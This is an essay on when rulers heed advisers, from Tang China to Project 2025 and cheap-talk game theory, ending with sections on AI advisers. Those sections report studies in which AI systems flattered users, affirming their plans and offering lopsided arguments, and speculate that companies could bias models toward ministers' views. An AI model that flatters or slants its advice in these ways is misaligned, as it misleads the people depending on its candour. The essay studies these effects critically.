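Convincing evidence that advice had influence usually comes from a decision that changed. President George W. Bush created the weapons intelligence commission of 2005 mainly to relieve political pressure after American forces failed to find weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. The commission proposed merging parts of the FBI into a national security service. The FBI's director opposed this and the White House had not considered anything so large, but Bush ordered the merger. A senior FBI official, a Justice Department official and a counterterrorism official in Bush's administration told Tama that the commission was the reason. The merger required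 no sacrifice from Bush himself, though, and he had not asked the commission to examine how the White House had used the intelligence, which was what his critics most wanted to know.

Low acceptance rates can also understate influence. Bush rejected the main proposals of the Iraq Study Group in 2006, but campaign officials told Tama that Barack Obama, then a senator, deliberately based his plan for ending the war on them. Hastedt thought Tama stretched the idea of success by including this. Other researchers have studied influence on public debate rather than on decisions. Christensen and Hesstvedt, in *The influence of advisory commissions on policy debates*, counted citations to the reports of nearly 1,600 Norwegian commissions and found that those with more academic members had more impact. But a citation may come from someone attacking the report, and an often-cited report may not change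 any decision.

### Crises and access to the ruler

Both Tama and the Swiss researchers found that governments listen more in an emergency. Tama thinks disasters and scandals make the existing policy unpopular, so politicians need a proposal to unite behind, and a unanimous report from respected members of both parties gives them one. He thinks the members' political standing usually matters more than their expertise. He also notes that commissions lead to more reform when they are appointed to deflect criticism than when they are appointed to promote reform.

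In Switzerland, an emergency alone was not enough to get advice accepted. During the spring of 2020 the task force reported directly to the political leadership. In Eichenberger and colleagues' statistical model, a rise from 6 to 47 hospital admissions a day in that period increased the chance that its advice would be fully implemented from 32% to 67%. From late June its advice had to pass through the public health office first, and parties, interest groups and other scientists had begun to criticise it. The same rise in admissions then increased the chance only from 24% to 26%. October had about three times as many admissions a day as April, but the government acted on a smaller share of the advice.

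The researchers attribute the change to the task force's loss of status. This is plausible but hard to prove from a single before-and-after comparison. The cabinet also had to consult the regional governments again from June, and it may already have adopted the easiest measures.

Contrary to the researchers' expectations, the odds that the government implemented a piece of advice were less than half as high when it had requested the advice as when the task force had volunteered it. The researchers suggest that ministers asked about the most controversial questions, or that ministers paid more attention to advice on subjects they knew less about.

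The importance of crises makes advice on long-run questions less likely to be accepted, because people who are not yet born cannot put pressure on politicians the way a bombing or a full hospital does.

### Think tanks and governments that already agree

Some of the highest acceptance rates were for advisers the government had not appointed. In January 1981, as Reagan took office, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, published *Mandate for Leadership*, a book of about 2,000 recommendations for his government. Heritage later said that the government had carried out or begun about 60% of them within a year. In 2018 it said that Donald Trump had embraced 64% of the 334 recommendations in a later edition.

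Heritage produced both counts itself and had an incentive to inflate them to impress donors. It could have raised the figures by defining "begun" loosely. But the figures are believable, because Heritage wrote for presidents who already shared most of its aims. A Reagan official who wanted lower taxes and a larger defence budget had little reason to resist a book that explained how to get them.

Project 2025 went further. Heritage and dozens of allied groups published a new *Mandate for Leadership* in 2023 and built a database of people whom the next Republican president could hire. Trump said during the 2024 campaign that he knew nothing about the project. After winning, he chose Russell Vought, who had written its chapter on the president's office, as budget director, and Brendan Carr, who had written the chapter on communications, as chairman of the Federal Communications Commission. Volunteers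 who tracked the project, most of them worried by it, put progress at about half of some 320 objectives after Trump's first year back in office, though Heritage's supporters and opponents both have reasons to report a high number.

Much of this probably did not come from Project 2025 influencing Trump's goals. One of its best-known proposals was to make career civil servants easier to dismiss by moving them into a new category, called Schedule F. Trump had created Schedule F himself in October 2020, and Joe Biden abolished it three months later. When Trump brought it back on his first day in office in 2025, people tracking Project 2025 could count this as advice he had adopted, although the policy was already his own. Project 2025 mostly prepared the details and the staff, which let him move faster.

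Moorhouse and MacAskill describe politicians as choosing advisers with a similar outlook and asking them how to put it into practice. This record fits that description well, but it does not show that the same presidents would have refused good advice that conflicted with their goals, since Heritage had little reason to offer any.

### Experiments on politicians and officials

Experiments can show whether advice changed politicians' minds or they already agreed with it, because researchers decide at random who receives the advice. Any later difference between politicians who received it and those who didn't should then be due to the advice.

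Nathan Lee, a political scientist, surveyed local and state policymakers across the United States about needle exchanges for drug users, the safety of genetically modified food, and rent control. According to Gaines's summary for the American Political Science Association, all of them read a short account of each debate, and a randomly chosen group also read what most experts thought. Policymakers in that group were more likely to agree with the experts, even when that meant disagreeing with their own party's usual position. Lee then showed the experts' views to the other policymakers and asked them again, and those who had agreed least with the experts changed their views the most.

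That is encouraging, but people who already agree can't shift much further, and someone who answers the same question twice can easily guess what the researcher hopes to see. A politician who changes a survey answer also takes none of the electoral risk of voting for a needle exchange.

In a study published in 2021, Jonas Hjort and colleagues tested how research affects officials' beliefs and policy decisions in 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In one experiment, mayors and other officials were willing to pay to learn the results of policy research, and they revised their beliefs when they saw the findings. They valued large studies more than small ones. In another, the researchers told a random group of mayors about evidence that reminder letters, a cheap way to raise revenue, get more taxpayers to pay on time. Informing a mayor made the municipality 10 percentage points more likely to use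 such letters.

Governments often fail to act on good evidence, even when they have produced it themselves. Stefano DellaVigna, Woojin Kim and Elizabeth Linos followed 30 American cities that had run 73 trials of small changes to their letters and other messages, with help from a team of behavioural scientists. The cities went on to use the tested change in only 27% of cases, and the strength of the results was a poor predictor of which changes they adopted. Adoption depended more on whether the city already sent the message. If it did, officials kept the improved wording 67% of the time, but if the trial had required a new message, they kept it only 12% of the time. None of this required officials to give up a strongly held belief, but a new message needed somebody to take charge of it, while an existing letter went out each year anyway.

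In experiments with 954 Danish local politicians, published in 2019, Martin Baekgaard and colleagues showed the politicians figures on how satisfied people were with two providers of a public service and asked which had done better. The question had a correct answer, but when the providers were identified as public and private, politicians tended to misread figures that conflicted with their views on privatisation. Politicians who received more evidence relied more heavily on their prior attitudes, although the researchers had expected more evidence to correct the misreading.

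The politicians' different tasks may explain why these results differ from Lee's. Lee told his policymakers what experts had concluded, which left little to interpret. The Danish politicians had to work out the answer from figures, on a question that divides left from right in Denmark as in most countries. A clear statement of expert agreement may be harder to explain away than a table. Lee's policymakers might also have resisted more if he had chosen subjects more central to their politics.

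### Moral advice and technical advice

Nearly all of this evidence concerns advice on how to achieve goals that officials already had. The Brazilian mayors already wanted people to pay their taxes, and American officials already wanted to prevent terrorist attacks. No one in the four sets of experiments told politicians that they were pursuing the wrong goal.

The Swiss study comes closest to comparing moral advice with technical advice. The task force had ten expert groups, including one for "Ethics, Legal, Social" questions. Eichenberger and colleagues combined this group's recommendations with those of the economics group. In one version of their model, the combined recommendations had about half the odds of being implemented that other advice had. This difference was only weakly significant and disappeared in another version, although the two groups' advice also took longer to have an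 effect. The researchers attribute this to competition from business associations and trade unions, which had their own access to the government. Because the result covers both economic and ethical advice, it doesn't show whether ministers were less willing to hear that something was morally wrong.

Advice that looks technical may also contain a moral judgement. When an FDA committee votes that a drug's benefits outweigh its risks, its members have also decided how much risk a desperate patient should be free to accept. In counts of how often advice is accepted, that vote is weighted the same as a vote on dosage instructions.

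Tama's work includes a few commissions on openly moral subjects. The lowest of his 51 scores, 1.33, went to one that reported in 1992 on which military jobs should be open to women. It advised keeping women out of combat aircraft, but a new government opened those jobs to them the following spring. Most people today would probably call that a good decision, so the low score doesn't show that a ruler rejected good moral advice.

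President Lyndon Johnson appointed the Kerner Commission after riots in American cities in 1967. It told him that white institutions had created the Black ghetto and white society condoned it. Tama (2011), in *Three Cheers for Blue-Ribbon Panels*, writes that the report sold more than two million copies but produced no significant changes in policy. The crisis and the enormous publicity would have helped in most of Tama's cases, but this report also implied that Johnson's own social programmes were failing.

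From the nineteenth century, the Canadian state took Indigenous children from their families and put them in residential schools, where many suffered abuse and thousands died. In 2015 Canada's Truth and Reconciliation Commission issued 94 "calls to action". The Yellowhead Institute, an Indigenous-led research centre, judged that Canada had completed 13 of the 94 by the end of 2023. The federal government, counting only the calls that involved it, said more than 85% were complete or well under way.

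Public pressure mattered here too. In May 2021 a First Nation announced that it had found possible unmarked graves at a former school in British Columbia. Within a month Parliament had created a national day of remembrance and added Indigenous rights to the citizenship oath. The commission had requested both changes six years earlier, and neither required the government to give up much money or power.

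## What separates advice that worked from advice that did not

Canada's government acted first on requests it could meet with little sacrifice, and several rulers in the seven historical cases did the same. The small sacrifice involved is only one possible explanation for why some advice worked. The table compares the cases on the five questions that matter most to any explanation, using the standard stated for each case to determine whether the advice worked.

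| Case | Did the ruler seek it? | Was it candid? | Was it good? | Did the ruler adopt it? | Did the decision last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang court | Yes, repeatedly | Mostly | Yes | On some building projects, but not on the Goguryeo war | No, he built on a larger scale after 640 |
| Spanish crown | Yes on conversion and treatment, no on its right to rule | Mostly | Mostly, but importing slaves was a terrible proposal | Much of it, in 1542 | The ban on enslavement did, with exceptions; the plan to end the encomienda did not |
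| Sterilisation | Sometimes; supporters often volunteered it | Often not | No | Yes in the US, Germany and Sweden; no in Britain | For decades |
| Nuclear weapons | In 1945 only on how to use the bomb; in 1949 yes | Yes, but the 1945 dissent never reached Truman | Disputed | Support for using the bomb, yes; moral objections, no, except on Kyoto | Kyoto stayed off the list |
| Four commissions | Yes | Yes | Mostly; cannabis and embryo research are disputed | Yes for three of the four, sometimes years late | Yes |
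| Climate change | Usually | Fairly, though the earliest reports did not urge cuts | Mostly | British targets, but few British policies; little in the US | So far in Britain; not in the US |
| Interrogation | Yes, but only on legality | No, the lawyers overstated their certainty | No | At once | Until 2009, in changing forms |

The advice on sterilisation and interrogation was overconfident and mistaken. In the Tang, Spanish and British climate cases, rulers received sound, candid advice but turned down much of it.

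Someone who already knows the outcomes can make almost any explanation fit seven cases. The most useful comparisons are therefore within a single case, between advice a ruler accepted and advice the same ruler refused from much the same people.

### What acting would cost the ruler

How much rulers had to give up to follow the advice explains more of these comparisons than anything else. Taizong demolished a tower on advice but would not give up a war. Charles V took theologians' advice on baptism but silenced them when they discussed his right to the Americas. British ministers adopted the Climate Change Committee's carbon budgets but rejected or sidestepped most of its other recommendations.

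The cost that mattered was the cost to the ruler, in power, revenue or votes, and not the cost to the country.

This explanation becomes circular if we call advice burdensome just because a ruler refused it. Dudley's study of the British climate committee largely avoids this problem. Ministers were less likely to accept recommendations that included a target, and anyone can check whether a recommendation has a target without knowing how ministers replied.

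Charles V is the main exception, because he enacted the New Laws and later halted conquests at some risk to his power and revenue. Even he gave up the most expensive clause when colonists rebelled.

Rulers also adopted bad advice partly because it offered their governments something they already wanted, while the harm fell on other people. The slave licences that Las Casas requested raised royal revenue, sterilisation was expected to save Virginia money, and the interrogation memos protected officials from prosecution.

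Whether rulers asked about ends or only about means is a poorer guide to whether they followed the advice. Asking about ends gets moral advice on the record, but the ruler can still refuse it. Narrow questions kept the main moral issue out of the official answers in 1945 and 2002. But Congress asked the Shafer Commission an open question about marijuana, and Nixon still rejected the answer. British ministers found it easier to accept a distant goal than the means of reaching it.

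### Resistance, duties to reply and delay

Organised resistance explains why governments reversed or refused advice in several cases. Armed colonists in Peru forced Charles to retreat from good advice, while Labour MPs and the Catholic Church helped keep eugenic sterilisation out of British law. Scientists and patients campaigned for embryo research and helped to save it. Resistance can stop good advice as well as bad, because its strength depends on who stands to lose and how much power they have. The miners of Hispaniola, Carrie Buck and the CIA's prisoners had almost no power, and people not yet born cannot organise.

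It does not explain the Goguryeo war, though. Nearly all of Taizong's advisers opposed his leading the army, and no known faction forced him to go.

A legal duty to respond to advice made governments reply more reliably than it made them act. British ministers answered their climate advisers every year but seldom accepted a recommendation in full. They might have accepted fewer without the duty, but nobody can measure this because there was no comparable committee without such a duty. The duty did let Dudley count the refusals and voters read them.

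Time helped the Wolfenden and Warnock committees, whose main recommendations became law after ten and six years respectively. In both cases Parliament's membership changed or campaigners used the delay to win support. Time alone helped other advisers much less. British ministers became less receptive to advice on cutting emissions after the first few years, and Congress has still not enacted the Shafer Commission's proposal after more than half a century. Delay also harmed people, including the men whom British courts convicted between 1957 and 1967 under the law that the Wolfenden committee had recommended changing.

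### Why advisers with different goals are hard to believe

A ruler may refuse sound advice because he does not believe it. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much an adviser can credibly tell someone whose goals differ from the adviser's. Economists call such communication "cheap talk" because sending a message takes no money or effort.

Suppose a governor knows how much flood relief his province needs, on a scale from 0 to 1, and every amount is equally likely. The emperor does not know the amount but wants to send exactly what the province needs. The governor wants him to send a small amount *b* more than that. Each man's loss is the square of the gap between what the emperor sends and what that man wants. The emperor knows *b* but cannot check the governor's claims.

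An exact figure would not be credible. If the province needed 0.40 and *b* was 0.05, the governor would report 0.45 as long as the emperor believed him. The emperor would learn to subtract 0.05, so the governor would add 0.10, and the exaggeration would continue. Broad categories such as "a little" or "a lot" can be credible, because a governor who exaggerates has to claim the next category up and may get much more than he wants.

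The widths of the categories follow from what the governor prefers at a border between two of them. The emperor responds to each category by sending its midpoint. For the categories to hold, a governor whose province is exactly at the border must like both midpoints equally, so his ideal amount must lie halfway between them. If the border is at *t*, the lower category has width *w* and the upper one has width *v*, then:

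*t* + *b* = ½[(*t* − *w*/2) + (*t* + *v*/2)]

This simplifies to *v* = *w* + 4*b*, so each category is 4*b* wider than the one below it, or 0.2 wider when *b* = 0.05. Three categories then have widths *w*, *w* + 0.2 and *w* + 0.4, which must add up to 1, so *w* is about 0.133. The governor can say that the need is below 0.133, between 0.133 and 0.467, or above 0.467. A fourth category would require 4*w* + 1.2 = 1, which would give the narrowest category a negative width.

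In general, the governor can send *j* different messages only if *b* is below 1/[2*j*(*j* − 1)]. For two messages that limit is 0.25, so at 0.25 or above nothing he says is informative. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (Jain and Roy, 2026) also gives a formula for the emperor's remaining error. The last column below, calculated with that formula, shows how much advice improves on sending 0.5 every time.

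| Difference in goals, *b* | Most messages possible | Share of the emperor's average squared error that advice removes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 96% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 81% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 63% |
| 0.20 | 2 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0% |

These are the best possible results. As the economist Alexander Wolitzky explains in *Cheap Talk* (2024), an MIT lecture, there is always another stable outcome in which the ruler ignores the adviser and the adviser has no reason to say anything useful. This mistrust hurts the adviser too. In the flood example, both the ruler and the governor would do better on average if the governor could guarantee that he was telling the truth.

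The categories are widest at the end of the scale towards which the governor exaggerates. With *b* = 0.05, "a lot" covers more than half the range, so the emperor can barely tell a serious flood from a catastrophe. Similarly, an adviser known for raising alarms struggles to convey how serious a danger is when the danger is greatest.

Advice about ends is hardest to believe when the adviser's values differ most from the ruler's. A ruler who knows that his minister hates war will suspect him of inflating his estimate of the casualties, even if it is honest. Las Casas tried to reduce this suspicion by presenting justice as the way to secure the king's title. Stimson supported using the atomic bomb, which may have made Truman more willing to trust him about Kyoto. Strauss, by contrast, could warn Truman that the scientists who opposed the hydrogen bomb had overstated the risk of polluting the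 atmosphere.

Disbelief cannot explain every refusal, since Taizong was teaching his advisers' warning to his heir while he prepared for war.

### How argument can escape the model

Crawford and Sobel's result assumes that advisers give up and risk nothing by speaking, that the ruler cannot verify their claims, and that goals stay fixed. Advisers can sometimes change each of these conditions.

Advisers can give an objection more weight by taking a personal risk to make it. When Alberto Mora threatened to sign his memo on the abuse of prisoners, he put his objections on the record and risked his standing at the Pentagon, which made them harder to dismiss than if he had raised them in another conversation. Resigning can have the same effect, although it also removes the adviser.

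Advisers can also offer something the ruler can check. Punnett's calculation that sterilisation would take thousands of years to eliminate a recessive condition was correct whatever he thought of eugenics. Moral arguments can work similarly. A ruler doesn't have to trust Las Casas to see the force of his question about how many people a war of rescue would kill. But the ruler has to be willing to check. The Danish politicians misread figures on public services even though they had all the information they needed.

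For advice about ends, the model's most important assumption is that the ruler's goals are fixed, because such advice aims to change them. When Wei Zheng shamed Taizong over the tower, he told the emperor almost nothing new. He got him to care more about his duty to his father than about seeing his wife's tomb. The model leaves out this kind of persuasion, so it is not evidence that such persuasion is impossible. The historical cases suggest that it is uncommon when the ruler has much to lose.

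An adviser with fixed goals and a well-known bias can still be credible when comparing options. Wolitzky gives the example of a seller with two goods and a buyer who will take at most one. The seller gains nothing by claiming that both are excellent, since he would say so even if it were false. But he has no motive to lie about which is better, and an honest ranking raises the chance of a sale from one-half to two-thirds. Similarly, a health official who always wants more money might be credible about which hospital needs it most.

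How much advisers' goals differ from rulers' can also vary with circumstances. Jain and Roy suggest that when the economy is doing well, spending agencies want even more money than the treasury wants to give them, so their reports on local needs become less credible. An emergency might have the opposite effect by giving rulers and advisers the same aim. That would fit the Swiss COVID-19 task force's success in the spring of 2020, but not its weaker results that October, when hospital admissions were higher.

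*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) cites laboratory studies in which people revealed less as goals diverged, but often more than the theory predicts. The paper's own tests found the same pattern in language models.

### When a second adviser helps

A ruler who doubts one adviser can consult another. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 1999) extends Crawford and Sobel's model to two fully informed advisers who speak in turn and hear each other. It finds that the benefit of consulting both depends on which way each adviser is biased.

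If both advisers want more than the ruler does, consulting the one whose goals differ more from the ruler's adds nothing. Suppose one governor has a *b* of 1/40 and another has a *b* of 1/9. The first alone would remove about 90% of the emperor's error, and the second alone about 60%. Consulting both removes no more than the first would alone, because the first can exaggerate slightly and expect the second to agree.

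Consulting two advisers who lean in opposite directions always helps unless both are extremists. Each has a reason to correct the other, and over part of the range of possible situations they reveal the exact truth. This can happen even when neither would have said anything useful alone.

The cases broadly support the warning about like-minded advisers. The professions that endorsed eugenics on one another's authority increased the number of endorsements without adding evidence. The lawyers who approved the CIA's methods gained little from consulting the agency's own psychologists.

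Advisers who disagreed with each other gave rulers better information, but the rulers did not always make better decisions. Truman heard serious arguments for and against developing the hydrogen bomb and chose the side that matched his fear of the Soviet Union. Charles V's panel heard Las Casas and Sepúlveda at length and reached no verdict. A ruler who hears both sides can pick the adviser who already agrees with him, and a model with fixed goals and no politics does not account for this.

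### Loyalty, ability and the adviser's safety

Rulers also choose whom to listen to. Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin built a model of why a dictator might deliberately appoint a less able chief minister, or vizier. They use "loyal" to describe a vizier who will not betray the ruler to his enemies, which is different from agreeing with the ruler's goals.

Suppose a plotter asks the vizier to help overthrow the ruler. An able vizier can use the same judgement that makes him a good adviser to assess whether the plot is likely to succeed. He can refuse a weak plotter and join a strong one, so betrayal is fairly safe for him. A less able vizier cannot tell weak plotters from strong ones and risks execution if he joins, so he is more likely to stay loyal.

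A ruler cannot easily secure a vizier's loyalty with rewards and threats. The vizier may doubt that the ruler will keep a promise to reward him once the danger has passed, and a ruler who has lost power cannot punish him for betrayal. A ruler who feels threatened may therefore accept worse advice in return for safety, while a more secure ruler can risk appointing more capable advisers.

In *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), Sonin called his model a "toy model", meant to give a rough idea of how things work rather than exact forecasts. A related paper, Zakharov's *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (2016), considers what subordinates could expect if they left the dictator's service. A capable minister who could work for the next ruler has less reason to protect the present one. The political scientist Scott Gehlbach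 and two colleagues have been developing a related model in which the dictator's right-hand man can try to replace him in a coup.

Egorov and Sonin's model lends some support to Seth Herd's view that a secure ruler would govern better, because a secure ruler could tolerate abler advisers. But the model does not fit Taizong well. He promoted the capable Wei Zheng when his own position was least secure, perhaps because a scholar without an army could do him more good than harm. His order for Liu Ji to kill himself over a suspected plot fits the model better.

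The model also applies poorly to most of the modern cases. Mary Warnock, for example, could not have overthrown the British government. Modern leaders more often fear leaks, public resignations and political rivals, which might also lead them to prefer loyal advisers.

Advisers' own safety had a clearer effect on how candidly they spoke than on whether rulers followed their advice. Chinese censors fell silent after the Jiaqing emperor exiled Hong Liangji. Members of Britain's climate committee could criticise ministers safely, but ministers still rejected much of their advice.

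### What leaders bring to the conversation

The choice of advisers matters even though the ruler has the last word. Jost, Kertzer and colleagues (2023), in *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making*, assembled records of 2,685 deliberations between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. They argue that advisers' attitudes to the use of force influenced what the country did by shaping the advice they gave. This is evidence against the idea that advisers merely endorse decisions their leaders have already made. Some of that influence may still originate with the president, who chooses most of the advisers.

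Saunders (2017), in *No Substitute for Experience*, argues that a seasoned team cannot make up for a president's inexperience. The paper compares the American wars against Iraq in 1991 and 2003, when several of the same officials advised both presidents. George H. W. Bush had been ambassador to the United Nations, director of the CIA and vice president, whereas his son had almost no background in foreign policy.

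Saunders gives three reasons why the leader's experience matters. An experienced leader can spot gaps in a plan, and his advisers prepare more carefully because they expect good questions. An inexperienced leader gives advisers more freedom, which can make them overconfident and less inclined to look for unwelcome information. He may also sideline a dissenter with a strong reputation, because open disagreement would draw attention to his inexperience.

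Planning for Iraq after the 2003 invasion illustrates all three. Bush asked his national security adviser, "A humanitarian army is going to follow our army into Iraq, right?" Two weeks before the invasion, he asked General Tommy Franks about security after the war. Franks said there would be "lord mayors" in the main towns, and Bush asked little more. Donald Rumsfeld, the defense secretary, controlled the Pentagon's planning for the occupation and defined the job to fit the small force he wanted. Colin Powell had the standing to challenge these assumptions but was outside the dominant group.

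Briefing Bush more thoroughly might not have solved the problem. Saunders argues that leaders need existing knowledge of a complex subject to understand what a new fact implies and to notice what is missing. If so, better advice may not fully make up for a poor decision-maker, who still has to recognize when an answer is inadequate.

Two wars cannot prove the theory, because they differed in other ways. The attacks of 11 September 2001 came between them, Iraq had changed, and the younger Bush aimed to remove the Iraqi government, which his father had left in place. Saunders also studies how leaders assess risk, which is mostly a question of how to achieve a goal. An experienced president might have planned the occupation better and still not asked whether the invasion was right.

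The interrogation programme began under the same inexperienced president, and his staff reportedly decided not to brief him on the techniques. A leader who knew the CIA well might have asked who had tested the psychologists' claims, though he might also have trusted the agency more. Saunders acknowledges that experience can make a leader's views harder to change. Taizong's success as a general may have made him surer that his advisers were wrong about Goguryeo.

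## What the record implies for rulers with AI advisers

AI advisers could remove some causes of past failures. Taizong often lacked reliable news from the provinces, and British officials complained that they had too little time to assess new ideas from the climate committee. A government with capable AI could get a detailed assessment the same afternoon and ask as many follow-up questions as it liked. It could also check its experts' claims. Legislators who approved sterilisation had no easy way to learn that the doctors endorsing eugenics had never tested it, but they could have found out by using an AI system to search the medical journals.

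An AI system has no family for an emperor to exile, no security clearance to lose and no promotion to seek, so it has less reason than a civil servant to hold back a recommendation that a minister will dislike. But the interests of the company that supplies it could still bias its advice. A company that wants government contracts might make its model more agreeable to ministers. Goldhaber, in *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, suspects that AI companies would also have a strong incentive to push subtly against worries about catastrophic risks from their own technology.

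### What the ruler still controls

A ruler who takes advice from AI still chooses the adviser. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill said that a handful of people at AI companies currently decide how these systems use their discretion. A government powerful enough to give those people orders could choose for itself. In the interview *Carl Shulman on government and society after AGI* (artificial general intelligence), the researcher Carl Shulman describes how this could go wrong for the rulers themselves. If Iran's ruling clerics noticed that some AI systems weakened their users' faith and others strengthened it, they would probably choose the second kind and use it themselves, and each round of advice would make them more extreme. Shulman thinks better scientific understanding could help leaders avoid deluding themselves by accident, but would do little for a regime committed to its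 delusions.

The ruler also decides what to ask his advisers. In 1945 officials asked physicists how to use the atomic bomb, and in 2002 the CIA asked lawyers only whether its methods broke the law against torture. An AI system could point out that a question was too narrow, as a good human adviser might, but the ruler could tell it to answer only what he had asked.

Finally, someone still loses when a ruler acts on moral advice. No amount of information would have disarmed the colonists in Peru who forced Charles V to withdraw his inheritance clause. But a better adviser might have found terms that the colonists would accept. When Britain abolished slavery in most of its empire in 1833, Parliament set aside £20 million to compensate slave owners, which bought off much of the opposition (the enslaved people received nothing). If AI can find more bargains of this kind, and cheaper ones, rulers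 may follow moral advice more often without becoming any more moral. This seems the best reason to expect AI to do better than past advisers on decisions where rulers have a lot to lose.

### A calculation with invented numbers

For good advice to have a lasting effect, the ruler has to seek it, the adviser has to give it candidly, it has to be right, the ruler has to adopt it, and the decision has to last. Suppose the chances of these steps are 0.3, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.7, each assuming that the earlier steps succeeded. These numbers are invented, because nobody has measured the real ones. Multiplying them gives about a 4% chance of a lasting effect. The table shows how that result changes when some of the numbers change.

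| Scenario | Sought | Candid | Right | Adopted | Kept | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human adviser | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 4.0% |
| Perfectly candid and accurate AI | 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 8.4% |
| The same AI, and its quality makes the ruler ask more and listen more | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 25.2% |
| The same AI, but the ruler resents its bluntness | 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 4.2% |

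Making the adviser perfectly candid and accurate roughly doubles the chance of success, but that chance stays low because the ruler seldom asks for advice and often rejects it. Doubling the chance that the ruler takes the advice, without improving the human adviser, would help nearly as much.

The second row changes two numbers and holds the rest fixed, though the others would probably rise too, because people consult advisers who have been right before and a better argument is more likely to persuade. The third row allows for this, and the result is six times the starting figure. But the other numbers could instead fall. Wei Zheng left awkward passages of Mencius out of his digest for Taizong, and Taizong might have stopped listening to an adviser who left nothing out. In the last row, that effect cancels almost all the benefit of a perfect adviser.

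The calculation also leaves out the harm that bad advice does. If the ruler is as willing to adopt wrong advice as right advice, the chance that he asks the human adviser, gets a candid but mistaken answer and adopts it is 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 3.8%. A perfectly accurate adviser would reduce this to zero. For the people whom governments sterilised on experts' advice, that would have been the more important improvement.

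### What AI advice does to people's choices

The third row assumes that people act more readily on advice they think is better. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this with a moral decision in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*. They entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the choice with ChatGPT, some with another participant, and some with nobody.

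People rated the AI as much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. Yet those who talked to it chose to give £25.80 on average, compared with £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice. These differences were small enough to be due to chance. With roughly 150 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect in either direction.

The conversations help to explain the result. The AI affirmed the person's plan in 87% of them, compared with 47% for human advisers, and never challenged the plan outright. When it suggested an amount, the average was about £37, compared with £36 for human advisers. The model had moved towards the user's view in conversation. When the researchers put the decision to the same model outside a conversation, it gave the entire £97 to charity all 20 times.

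The experiment is therefore weak evidence that people reject demanding moral advice, because hardly anyone received any. It is better evidence that current AI softens its advice, as human advisers do, even though it has no job to protect. Participants also thought the more agreeable advisers were less manipulative, which would help a flattering system keep a ruler's trust.

A larger experiment, Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), had a more encouraging result. Its 1,500 participants worked on a selection from 30 tasks, including investing money, sharing it with a stranger and judging public policies. They said which way they were leaning, and then some talked to an AI system before deciding while others decided without it. The AI was sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Of the 249 academics the researchers surveyed,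 82% predicted that this would push people further in the direction they already favoured.

Talking to the AI instead brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations on average, and the effect was no weaker in moral tasks than in others. The researchers think this happened because even flattering answers contained useful facts and considerations that people had overlooked. In tasks with a correct answer, accuracy improved slightly. An AI told to be more sycophantic lost some of this benefit, but still left people no more extreme than having no conversation did. Participants also found it less useful and less enjoyable, so flattery may not always attract customers.

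The two studies are compatible because Maier and colleagues mainly compared average donations, which can stay the same while generous and selfish people both move towards the middle. Moving towards the middle is also different from moving towards what is right. If one legislator in 1924 had wanted to sterilise everyone in an institution and another nobody, a conversation that moved both towards the middle would have made the second one's position worse.

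Neither experiment provides much evidence about rulers. The participants had formed their leanings a minute earlier, with small sums at stake, whereas rulers have often defended a position in public for years and have a lot to lose by dropping it. Maier and colleagues also cite earlier work in which advice to be dishonest made people more dishonest, whether it came from a person or an AI. Those participants stood to gain from following the advice, as did the rulers who welcomed profitable bad advice.

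### Human advisers may change what they say

Most rulers will probably keep human advisers too, and AI could make those advisers less candid. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) models an adviser who knows that his listener may also ask a chatbot, and who can predict its answer.

Suppose a minister and a president both think a flood barrier will cost £100 million, and the minister expects the president's chatbot to say £80 million. The president gives her own guess and each piece of advice equal weight. If the minister is certain that she will ask the chatbot, he should report £120 million, because the average of 100, 120 and 80 is 100. If there is only an even chance that she will ask, his best report in the model is about £106 million. Her final estimate is then roughly £103 million if she doesn't ask and £95 million if she does.

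In both cases, a minister who wants the president to reach the right figure gives her a wrong one. The model assumes she takes the figures at face value, but a president who knew what the minister was doing would start to discount them. Whether or not she discounts them, adding an adviser has made it harder for her to get an honest report.

Liu and Sinchaisri also ran a game in which 69 people forecast a city's needs. When both the main adviser and the personal assistant were AI systems, players still gave about a third of the weight to their own first guess. Some players did not ask the personal AI for advice when doing so took an extra step. A ruler might have more reasons not to ask, because hearing that a policy is wrong is far more sensitive than forecasting a city's needs.

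### How leaders use AI now

Il Blog di Beppe Grillo's *Quando il politico consulta ChatGPT, il caso del primo ministro svedese* (2025) discusses an interview in which Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told a business newspaper that he used AI tools for second opinions and sometimes asked whether his government should think the complete opposite. That is a better question than most of the rulers in the historical cases asked, though he did not say whether an answer had ever changed his mind.

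A month later Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced an AI "minister" called Diella, which he said would make public contracts free of corruption. Rama kept legal responsibility for it, although the announcement sounded like giving power to a machine. The government already professed the goal of honest tendering.

The most revealing case so far came from South Korea in October 2026. President Lee Jae Myung had been bringing the heads of two new investigative and prosecuting agencies into cabinet meetings. Critics, including a civic group friendly to his party, worried that this would compromise the agencies' independence. On 21 October Lee posted an answer from Google's Gemini that described the claim that the agency heads could not attend as sophistry and a denial of the president's constitutional authority.

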